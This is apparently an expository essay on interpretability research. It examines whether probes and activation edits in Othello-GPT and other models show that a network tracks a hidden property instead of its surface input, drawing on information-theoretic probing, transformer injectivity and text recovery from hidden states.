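# Exclusion assumptions in inferring what a model tracks from its internal representations

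## What is being inferred when an internal state is said to show what a model tracks?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then processes in order. The numbers at any point in the stack are the network's activations. They depend on the input and on the network's weights, which training adjusts. Because nobody designs the activations, researchers have to find out what, if anything, a given pattern of them corresponds to.

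Researchers often find that a model's activations carry a property that the input never states outright. The best-known example is a small network that receives only a list of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers can recover the positions of the black and white discs from its activations. Here the board position is the hidden property, and the moves, with their order and statistical associations, are the surface input. There is strong evidence that the network tracks the board, but the further claim that it tracks the board instead of the moves depends on an assumption that the Othello experiments do not test.

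### Othello-GPT

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. One move can therefore recolour discs several squares away, and a list of moves does not directly record these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on transcripts of Othello games in *Emergent World Representations*. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four centre squares start out full). The training data contained no board, colours or rules, and the model's only task was to predict the next move. The network started from random weights, so nothing in it initially marked B4 and C4 as neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random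 legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% before training. For a second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, the top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of cases.

A network could in principle predict legal Othello moves by storing transcripts. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, which stored transcripts cannot explain. Many other explanations remain possible, including rules of thumb about which moves tend to become available after which others.

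### Recovering the board from the activations

At each of Othello-GPT's eight layers, every move in the sequence has a vector of 512 activations. To test whether these vectors encode the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. It has to be small because a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out the board itself from whatever record of the moves remains in the activations, and its success would not show that Othello-GPT had done so.

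The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the vector of 512 activations, *W* holds one set of weights for each of the three answers, and softmax turns the three resulting totals into probabilities. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The random copy is needed for comparison because even an untrained network preserves some information about the moves, and because a probe that always answers "empty" is right about half the time.

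The linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. This raised the accuracy of linear probes on the same network from at most 75% to 99.6%. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Fixed directions in the activations therefore correspond to "mine" and "yours" but not to "black". Researchers call such a direction a feature once they have labelled it with a concept.

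The activations carry the board in the sense that one can predict it better with them than without them. A short program can compute the board from the moves without error, so the comparison must be with a deliberately limited predictor, and a random network is a lenient choice. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used a tougher baseline, a classifier that receives a record of who placed a disc where and when but never simulates a flip. It gets 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe, at 74% in Garg's replication, falls below this baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network has computed any flips. A nonlinear black/white probe reached 89%, closing less than half of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, although Garg trained it on fewer positions than the original work used. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99%, closing 92% of the gap.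 The claim that the network carries the board therefore survives a much harder test than the original one, with the strongest support for the "mine" and "theirs" labels.

### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can recover a property from a model's internal state even if the model does not use it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports an example. In a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, a linear probe recovers the board about as well as it does from the first layer of larger versions, but changing that internal board representation shows that the model does not use it to predict moves. A four-layer version does use it. Carrying a property must therefore be distinguished from tracking it. A model tracks a property if a state carrying it varies with the property and the model's behaviour depends on that state.

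Researchers establish dependence by intervening on an activation and measuring how the model's output changes. Li and colleagues took a partly played game and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different colour. Each adjustment has the form *x*′ = *x* − *α*∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures the mismatch between the probe's output and the board they wanted, and *α* sets the size of the step. They then ran the rest of the network and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

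For an altered board with *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for predictions made without the edit and scored against the same altered boards. A second set of 1,000 cases used altered boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, and the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The second set is stronger evidence because no game in the training data could have paired such a board with a next move, so stored associations between particular games and their continuations cannot account for the result.

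Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations, with no repeated optimisation. They found 0.10 errors against 2.72 for flipped discs and 0.02 against 2.73 for erased ones. An elaborate optimisation might push the network into an odd state that happens to yield the desired moves, but this is much less of a worry when adding one known vector is enough.

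The edits can change more of the internal board than intended. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin flipped the corner disc at A1 in a position where its colour should have made no difference to the legal moves. The internal disc at B2 flipped too, because the probe's directions for the two squares overlap, and the network wrongly gave a low probability to a legal move. The output still depended on the internal board, since it matched the board as it stood after the edit, including the change at B2.

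### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument from these experiments to "the board instead of the moves" runs as follows.

1. The input is a list of moves, and no token in it states the colour of any disc.
2. Probes recover the colours from the activations far better than the baselines do, so an internal state carries the board.
3. When researchers edit that state, the predicted moves change to fit the edited board, so the model's behaviour depends on the state.
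4. Therefore the model tracks the board.
5. If the model tracks the board, the moves affect its predictions only by way of the board.
6. Therefore the model tracks the board and does not also track the surface input.

Line 4 is the inclusive claim that the model tracks the hidden property, whatever else it tracks. It follows from lines 2 and 3 and the definition of tracking. Line 6 is the exclusive claim, and it needs line 5. Line 5 is an exclusion assumption, which is any premise added to get from the inclusive claim to the exclusive one. No experiment described so far establishes line 5.

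The sensible version of the exclusive claim is that the moves affect Othello-GPT's predictions only through its internal board. The moves must make some difference, since they are the model's only input and it must derive the internal board from them. If the claim were true, two different sequences of moves leading to the same board, with the same player to move, would produce the same predictions. The edits do not test this, because they change the internal board while the moves stay fixed. A test would need to compare different sequences of moves that lead to the same board.

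There are four possibilities for what the model tracks, and the two kinds of result cut them down differently.

| What the model tracks | Does the probe result exclude it? | Does the intervention result exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The board only | No | No |
| The surface input only | No, the board may be readable but idle | Yes |
| Both | No | No |
| Neither | No | Yes |

The "Neither" row describes a real possibility. The network might compute some other summary of the game, such as a running list of open squares with a score for each, and predict from that without using the board information in its activations. A probe for the board would still succeed. The probe does rule out the view that the network never computes the board in any form, which researchers took seriously before 2022. The entries under intervention hold for the positions that researchers tested. They also depend on the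 assumption that the edited state represents the board rather than something closely correlated with it, which is a question for theories of representation.

Othello-GPT was built to test the sceptical position in the second row, that language models track only surface statistics. Let H be "the model tracks the hidden property" and S be "the model tracks the surface input". The sceptic asserts S and not-H. Causal evidence of the kind above is evidence for H, and evidence for H is enough to refute the sceptic. The exclusive claim is that the model tracks only the hidden property, or H and not-S. It is easy to confuse with H because the wording differs only by the word "only". Evidence for H supports the first half of the exclusive claim but does not bear on whether S is true.

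The low error count after an edit is some evidence for the exclusive claim, and it probably limits how strong any direct route from the moves played to the output could be in the tested positions. Such a route should still favour the next moves that were legal before the edit and pull the predictions back towards them. An average of 0.12 errors shows little such pull. But Li and colleagues obtained that figure by overwriting activations at five successive layers, because a change at a single middle layer leaves later layers exposed to information from before the edit. This repeated overwriting keeps suppressing other influences, so the figure is a poor guide to how strong they are without it.

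Baldwin obtained near-perfect results in individual examples from a single edit at the fourth layer, which weakens this reply somewhat. The scoring is a separate problem because flipping one disc adds or removes fewer than three legal moves on average, as the unedited score of 2.68 reflects. Moves that are legal on both boards count as correct whatever produced them, so the test doesn't show how the network arrives at them.

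Baldwin also replaced the whole internal board, overwriting all 512 activations at the last move with values computed from a different game. Swaps after the fourth or fifth layer worked best. After earlier swaps, the internal board mostly reverted to the one that the true moves imply. This shows that the moves continue to influence the internal board well into the network, which is still the indirect route. It does not prove that the network tracks the moves as well. Showing a direct route would require evidence that the moves affect the predictions in a way that the internal board does not account for.

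Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, express the gap mathematically. They split a network into two functions: *f*₁ takes the input to an internal state *z*, and *f*₂ takes *z* to the output. A third function *g*, in practice a probe, maps *z* to the board. They call the internal model of the board causally complete if there is a function *φ* such that *f*₂(*z*) = *φ*(*g*(*z*)). This is very nearly the exclusive claim, since it means that the output depends on the internal state only through the board. Any two states that *g* maps to the same board therefore yield the same output.

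Their weaker condition, for a model that is merely causal, requires only that the board determine some chosen aspect of the output, such as which moves rank highest: *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *φ*(*g*(*z*)), where *h* picks out that aspect. The Othello edits are evidence for this weaker condition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider completeness a strong demand, perhaps attainable in synthetic tasks such as modular addition but unlikely ever to hold for ChatGPT.

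### Who makes the exclusive claim?

Hardly anyone explicitly claims that a model relies only on the representation found inside it. Li and colleagues ask whether language models "just memorize a collection of surface statistics" or rely on internal representations of the process behind the data. They answer that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board that is causally linked to its predictions. They claim only that this internal board can steer the network "in certain situations". These claims are all compatible with the model relying on other things as well. Nanda and colleagues add that the board circuit they found "does not explain the entire model". Three years after the original experiment, two of its senior contributors joined its first author in writing that Othello-GPT also relies on brittle heuristics, which in effect rejects the exclusive claim for their own example.

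Later work also makes no exclusive claim about what models track. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and compared their internal representations by aligning them with one another. They conclude that the models learn the board layout in addition to learning to play. The alignment is evidence about what the internal states carry, and it broadens the finding without ruling out that the models also track other things. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, reports that the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng took Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and understand the world to some extent. This popular reading goes well beyond Othello, but it is compatible with language models also using surface patterns.

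The nearest thing to an exclusive statement comes from first author Kenneth Li's popular account in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, though most of the article is carefully inclusive. Li compares the network to a crow that has overheard many games of Othello and keeps a copy of the board in birdseed on a windowsill. When a prankster rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, and Li concludes that it is "relying on more than surface statistics". That conclusion is right, but the story does not rule out that the crow is also still listening to the players.

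Li later writes, however, that the network's higher layers can predict the next move "solely based on the intervened internal activations", without unwanted influence from the original moves. Even taken at face value, this is a claim about a network under intervention, not the exclusive claim about the network in ordinary use. It is still stronger than the experiment warrants, because the edits had to continue from layer to layer to keep earlier information from returning.

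More often, the exclusive reading comes from how the question is phrased. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether Othello-GPT succeeds by "exploiting superficial statistics" or by continuously maintaining an internal representation of the board, and reports striking evidence for the representation. That answer is compatible with the network also exploiting statistics, but a reader who takes the "or" to mean "one and not the other" will conclude that it doesn't.

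## In what sense can a property be absent from the input?

A property can be "not in the input" in at least four senses, and in three of them a state can carry the property only by carrying something about the input. The exclusive claim is appealing largely because the hidden property seems to be absent from the input. For example, if the board appears in Othello-GPT's activations but nowhere in the list of moves, this can suggest that the network no longer represents the moves.

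### Four kinds of absence

Some properties are implied, meaning that they can be calculated from the input but aren't explicit in any token. For example, anyone who knows the rules of Othello can work out the state of the board from the moves.

Other properties depend on knowledge stored in the model's weights. When a prompt mentions Houston, for example, the activations may encode "Texas". The model must have learned that connection in training, because no calculation on the word "Houston" alone would produce it.

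A property can also be a hidden cause that helped produce the input but can be inferred from it only with some probability. The standard example is a hidden Markov process, which moves randomly between unseen states and emits a token at each step. The tokens make some states more likely than others, but often don't determine which state the process is in.

Finally, an experimenter can introduce a property by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. If the experimenter chooses the vector at random, the prompt contains no information about which one was added. Some tests of whether models can report their own states work this way.

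### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example that learning whether there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is fire. The formula is I(X;Z) = entropy(Z) − entropy(Z|X). Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and entropy(Z|X) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known. Conditional mutual information, I(H;X|Z), is the information that H and X share when Z is already known.

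From here on, X is the input, Z the hidden property and H an internal state that the network computes from X with fixed weights. The data-processing inequality states that

I(H;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

The proof is short. One can split the information that X and H jointly carry about Z in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(H;Z|X) = I(H;Z) + I(X;Z|H).

Anyone who knows X can compute H, so H adds nothing and I(H;Z|X) = 0. The last term cannot be negative, so I(H;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Z). The same kind of split, applied to what X and Z jointly carry about H, gives a second result that matters more for the exclusive claim:

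I(H;X) = I(H;Z) + I(H;X|Z).

Any information the state H carries about the hidden property Z is therefore part of the information it carries about the input X, so a state with one bit about Z has at least one bit about X. The only open question is how much information the state carries about the input beyond the hidden property, which is I(H;X|Z).

For an implied property such as the Othello board, the input X contains all the information about the property Z. For a hidden cause, X contains some information about Z, and the model's internal state can't contain more than X does.

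The limit also holds for stored knowledge, even though the weights seem to contribute something that the prompt lacks. The weights are the same for every prompt, and a constant carries no mutual information with anything. The city's name does vary, and I(X;Z) already measures what someone could learn from the name if they knew which city is in which state. Several American states have a city called Springfield, so if a prompt gives no other clue, the activations cannot identify the right state, however much geography the model has stored.

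The inequality does not apply to planted properties. Two runs with the same prompt but different added vectors produce different activations, so H is no longer a function of X and the step I(H;Z|X) = 0 fails. If a die roll picks the vector, I(X;Z) is zero while H may carry Z perfectly. This is the only case in which a state could carry the property without carrying any information about the input. It is rare in practice because the experimenter adds the vector to activations that already carry information about the prompt.

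Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. (The next section discusses whether real models behave like this.) One could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, and probing cannot find any extra. They suggested that researchers should instead study how easy the information is to extract, but they had no measure of this.

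### What a limited reader gains

An encrypted message and its decrypted version carry the same information in the sense above, because someone with unlimited computing power could get from one to the other. Nobody would say that they are equally useful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this observation into a definition. Let V be the set of predictors that some limited reader can use, for example all linear probes. The usable information from X about Z is

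I_V(X→Z) = L_V(Z) − L_V(Z|X),

where L_V(Z|X) is the lowest average value of −log *f*[*x*](*z*) that any predictor *f* in V can achieve, and L_V(Z) is the lowest it can achieve without seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula reduces to mutual information. If V is limited, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Decryption does this for a human reader, and a network that simulates every flip in an Othello game does it for a linear probe.

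Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this idea to measure what a state adds to a baseline B. The usual approach was to train one probe on the state and another on the baseline, then subtract. They point out a flaw in it. Most English words have a dominant part of speech, so a state that encoded the part of speech only for the ambiguous words would score worse than the bare words, although it contains just what they lack. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

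Perf([B;H]) − Perf([B;0]).

The first probe receives the baseline B and the state H side by side, and the second receives B with a row of zeros in place of H. The difference in their performance estimates the usable information in H about the property, conditional on B.

The correction changes the measurements. ELMo, an older language model, has two layers that take context into account. Simple subtraction gave the first layer 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond what the word itself provides, and the second 0.16, which suggested that the information decays. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, a smaller drop. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, this information also survived much deeper into the network than subtraction had indicated.

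If the baseline is the entire input, the ordinary conditional information I(H;Z|X) is always zero. Conditional usable information can still be positive, so it is the natural way to express what people mean when they say a network has worked something out.

There are other ways to limit the reader. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit how much data the reader learns from. With very few examples, the reader overfits and does worse with BERT's long vectors than with no vectors at all. With unlimited examples, their measure converges to usable information, or to ordinary mutual information if the reader's set of predictors includes the true one. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much structure a reader with limited computing power can extract from a whole dataset. One of their examples is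 Conway's Game of Life, where a few simple rules generate moving objects. A reader with unlimited computing power can simulate the rules, but a limited one gains by learning about the objects. Usable information is still used, partly because ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes.

### When is a world model more than a copy of the data?

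Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build a similar limit into their definition of a world model. A world *w* produces an input *α*(*w*), which the network turns into an internal state *f*₁(*α*(*w*)). The state contains a world model if a simple probe *g* can recover from it a simple description of the world *m*(*w*), such as the Othello board, so that *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *m*(*w*).

They add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. The world model is "learned" if no comparably simple function of the input gives the same result, and "emergent" if no comparably simple function of the output does. A sentiment classifier whose activations encode sentiment fails the second condition, because it has to output sentiment.

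The first condition is easier to fail than it looks. Suppose a network receives one measurement per time step from a physical system with *n* dimensions, and researchers find the system's full state in the network's activations. Under mild assumptions, a window of 2*n* + 1 successive measurements already contains a smoothly distorted copy of that state, so the network may have done little more than store those measurements.

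Place names are a more practical example. Probes can read the latitude and longitude of a named place from the activations of Meta's language model Llama-2, and researchers have taken this as evidence of an internal map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words it tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates, compared with about 87% for Llama-2's activations. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name, reached 79%. Llama-2 was still much more precise on those places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also ties the maps and timelines that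 probes find to patterns in word statistics, with proofs for simple word-vector models.

These vectors show that a good part of this "hidden" property is available from statistical associations, which belong to the surface input. They don't show that the coordinates are in the letters of a name, because the vectors are themselves trained on a large corpus. Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear map could predict from the static vectors. The variance that probes could explain fell from 88% to between 27% and 39%, while removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. In this case the state that carries the hidden property overlaps heavily with a record of word associations, which is a problem for the claim that the model tracks location instead.

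### A worked example with three bits

None of these measures shows whether a state also keeps the input. For example, let X be three fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let Z be their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. No single toss or pair of tosses carries any information about Z, because the remaining tosses are equally likely to make the total odd or even. All three together determine Z, so I(X;Z) = 1 bit, even though parity is about as absent from the surface of the input as an implied property can be.

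Now compare two internal states. One stores Z and nothing else. The other stores Z along with all three bits.

| | State stores Z alone | State stores Z and the three bits |
|---|---|---|
| Information about Z | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of a linear probe for Z | 100% | 100% |
| Gain in conditional probing, with X as the baseline | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about X | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Information about X beyond Z | 0 bits | 2 bits |

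The probe needs only the entry that stores Z, so it does equally well on both states. Conditional probing can't separate them either. A linear probe given only the three bits can't achieve a lower average log loss than it would by assigning each answer a probability of one half, so either state adds a full bit. Both states also count as "learned", because no linear function of the input gives the parity.

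The difference is in the last row. Once the parity is known, four of the eight possible inputs remain. The state that stores Z alone cannot distinguish between them, so I(H;X|Z) = 0. The other state identifies the input exactly, so I(H;X|Z) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A researcher could detect this difference only by holding the parity fixed and probing for the individual tosses, not by using a better probe for parity.

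A zero in that row would be strong evidence for the exclusive claim, provided that H includes everything that passes from the input to the output, because the input could then influence the output only through Z. If H is just the part of the activations that a probe picks out, the input could still influence the output through the other activations, independently of Z. A positive number does not refute the exclusive claim, because the extra bits may be present in the state without affecting the model's behaviour.

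### Beliefs about a hidden cause

With a hidden cause, the input does not determine Z, and the best that any reader can do is to assign a probability to each possibility. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. If a belief is a row of probabilities *η*, and the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting token *x*, then seeing *x* changes the belief to

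*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to one.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for these beliefs in a transformer they trained on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs from all possible sequences form a fractal. A linear regression recovered this fractal from the network's 64 activations. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression no longer recovered the fractal, so the fractal was not an artifact of the regression.

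The process's actual state is a hidden cause, but the belief is an implied property, because Bayes' rule computes it from the tokens. Two identical sequences produce identical activations even if the process was in different states when it emitted them. Different sequences emitted from the same hidden state Z will usually lead to different beliefs, so useful activations H must vary with the tokens even when Z is fixed, and I(H;X|Z) cannot be zero. The strongest possible exclusive claim is therefore that the network carries the belief and no other information about the tokens. The regression does not test this claim, because it identifies a plane in a 64-dimensional space and the other 62 dimensions could carry more information about the tokens.

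Another weakness of Mess3 as evidence is that its beliefs correspond closely to next-token predictions, so the network's task may force it to carry them. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a process that emits two random bits and then 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. The third token is again a parity, and no two of the tokens are correlated. The process has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This pattern appeared only in the activations of all layers together. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses its beliefs, so the result shows that it carries them but not that it tracks them.

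*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best hint that a network might keep little besides its beliefs. The training data merged the outputs of five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. One joint belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, while a separate belief about each would take 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, which leaves little room for a separate record of the tokens. But variance is a poor proxy for information, because a faint signal in the remaining 5% could still distinguish one sequence from another. Also, a belief that can take a great many values is itself a fairly detailed record of the tokens that produced it.

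These were small networks trained on artificial sequences. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports something similar in a pretrained language model. When the model reads a list of numbers drawn from a distribution, its beliefs about the distribution's mean and spread lie on smooth curved surfaces in the activations. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to ordinary language. While one language model, the teacher, wrote text, Jerpelea added one of eight vectors to its activations at every token, switching between them at random according to a fixed rule. The choice of vector was thus a planted property for the teacher and a hidden cause for a second model, the student, which trained only on the resulting text.

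An ideal observer that knew the switching rule and the teacher's exact word probabilities could name the active vector for 76.2% of tokens. No student can do better on average from the text alone. A probe on the student's best layer reached 57.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A probe on another student, trained on text in which the vectors switched in no particular order, still reached about 52% on the first student's text. Most of the first student's success therefore doesn't depend on having learned how the active vector switches. It can come from associations in the surface input, because each vector makes certain words more likely.

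## Does a state that carries the hidden property still carry the input?

In transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the complete state almost always identifies the exact input, so the exclusive claim can't mean that the input has disappeared from the activations as a whole. The claim could still be true if the input is missing from some part of the activations, or if it is present but doesn't affect the output.

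### Why different inputs give different states

A function is injective if it never maps two different inputs to the same output. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT is injective in this sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for a large class of other language models. Their result concerns the activations at the last token of a text, from which the model predicts the next token. If **r**(*s*; *θ*) is that state for a text *s* and weights *θ*, then with probability one

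*s* ≠ *s*′ ⟹ **r**(*s*; *θ*) ≠ **r**(*s*′; *θ*)

for every pair of texts that fit into the model's context window.

There are only finitely many texts of limited length, and their states lie in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Different texts can therefore have different states even though many steps inside a transformer lose information. Normalisation, for example, discards a vector's original length.

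The theorem covers decoder-only models, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Positions in BERT also draw on later ones, so the theorem doesn't prove the assumption about BERT. The initial weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, each of size less than 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around each point. Common activation functions such as GELU are real-analytic, but ReLU isn't, because it has a kink at zero.

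The proof takes two different texts and considers the function

*h*(*θ*) = ‖**r**(*s*; *θ*) − **r**(*s*′; *θ*)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the two texts collide, that is, produce the same state. Because the components are real-analytic, so is *h*. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One choice of weights that separates the two texts is therefore enough to show that almost every choice does.

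It is easy to choose weights that give two different texts different final states. If the texts differ in their last token, we can switch off the rest of the network so that the final state encodes only that token and its position. If they differ only at an earlier position, we can set an attention head, which moves information between positions, to copy from the place where they differ. Because such weights exist, random initial weights have zero probability of giving the two texts the same final state. There are finitely many pairs of texts, so the probability that any pair shares a final state is also zero.

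The probability that texts collide stays at zero after any fixed number of training steps. A gradient step moves the weights from *θ* to *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where *L* is the training loss and *η* the step size. This map is locally reversible almost everywhere, so it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that the guarantee for training also doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both common in training large models. More basically, the theorem guarantees that the states for different inputs differ, but not by any minimum amount. It also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so injectivity is no evidence that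 training taught the model to keep its input, let alone to use it.

### Collisions and recovery in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between its two states was below 10⁻⁶, and they found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last.

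A random sample might miss rare collisions, so they also took the ten texts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared all the results. They found no collisions in over 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the models' weights to 4 bits did not create any either. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead, which could cause collisions more directly, and found none at 8 bits and a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The hardest pairs to tell apart also became harder as texts got longer.

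Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers the text one token at a time, from left to right. It needs the activations at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. Once the first token is known, the second state depends only on the choice of second token, and so on. For a text of *T* tokens and a vocabulary of *V* tokens, this takes at most *T* × *V* trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per text, compared with over an hour when it tried candidates in random order.

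Other methods recover the input less reliably. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, searched for each token by adjusting a continuous vector and choosing a real token only at the end. On 10-token texts and the same small model, they recovered 66.9% of texts exactly, or 97.5% with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most failures involved common function words, whose input vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. Content words were recovered almost perfectly. Even when the method chose the wrong token, the correct one was usually near the top of the candidate list, so these errors reflect an incomplete search rather than missing information. In a direct comparison, SIPIT, which tests real tokens throughout, recovered all the texts and was at least 27 times faster.

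All of these methods use the states at every position. In principle the last state alone is enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient algorithm for that case. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small adapter that passes a single last-token state to a second language model, which writes out the text. This method recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token passages from Wikipedia. Word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, but the output kept the general topic much better than the exact words. For example, the method turned a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards into a list for the 80th.

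Performance collapsed when Zhao and colleagues paired the states with unrelated texts, so the second model was using the states and not just writing plausible Wikipedia sentences. A better decoder might recover more, so these figures are a lower limit on what the state contains. They show that a single state can in theory identify a long text, but that current tools can't recover most of its exact wording.

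### Are the recoverable directions the ones the model uses?

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, examined whether the directions in activation space that distinguish one text from another are also the directions that matter for prediction. In each of ten models, Bell identified the 128 directions at a middle layer along which a small push changes the loss the most. These directions accounted for about as much of the distance between a text and its nearest neighbour as 128 random directions would. That share is roughly √(128/*d*) for a state of *d* numbers, or about 18% for Mistral-7B (*d* = 4,096).

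Most of what distinguishes the texts therefore lies outside the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. Another of Bell's experiments is evidence against treating most of this recoverable information as unused. Deleting the 128 sensitive directions barely changed the predictions of the seven newer models. For Mistral-7B, the probability distributions before and after deletion differed by 0.06 nats. Keeping only those directions ruined the predictions, with changes of 5 to 10 nats in the three models for which Bell gives figures. Sensitivity to a small push is therefore a poor guide to what the model needs. The remaining directions contained nearly everything these models needed, as well as most of the differences between texts.

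The pattern reversed in three GPT-2 models, where deleting the sensitive directions did more damage than keeping only those directions. For the largest models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 samples, and they changed substantially when Bell split the samples in half, so the exact division between sensitive directions and the rest is unreliable.

Bell also tried to conceal the text by adding random noise to the state. None of the 1,536 noise patterns kept the predictions reasonably intact while making the text reasonably hard to identify. This suggests that ordinary models closely mix information about the exact text with the information behind their predictions. But Bell tested only Gaussian noise, so other types might give a different result. A network that Bell designed to keep the two kinds of information apart did meet both conditions, though it was somewhat worse at language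 modelling.

### Do descriptions of activations convey more than the input?

Some interpretability methods use a second language model, a verbaliser, to describe a target model's activations in words. Suppose the target's input mentions the United States and the verbaliser, given the target's activations, identifies the currency as the dollar. The target may have represented the dollar, or the verbaliser may have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own training.

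Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this possibility on two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activations of a single token into the verbaliser, which needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token in one layer. They used six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the input text and the question, without any activations.

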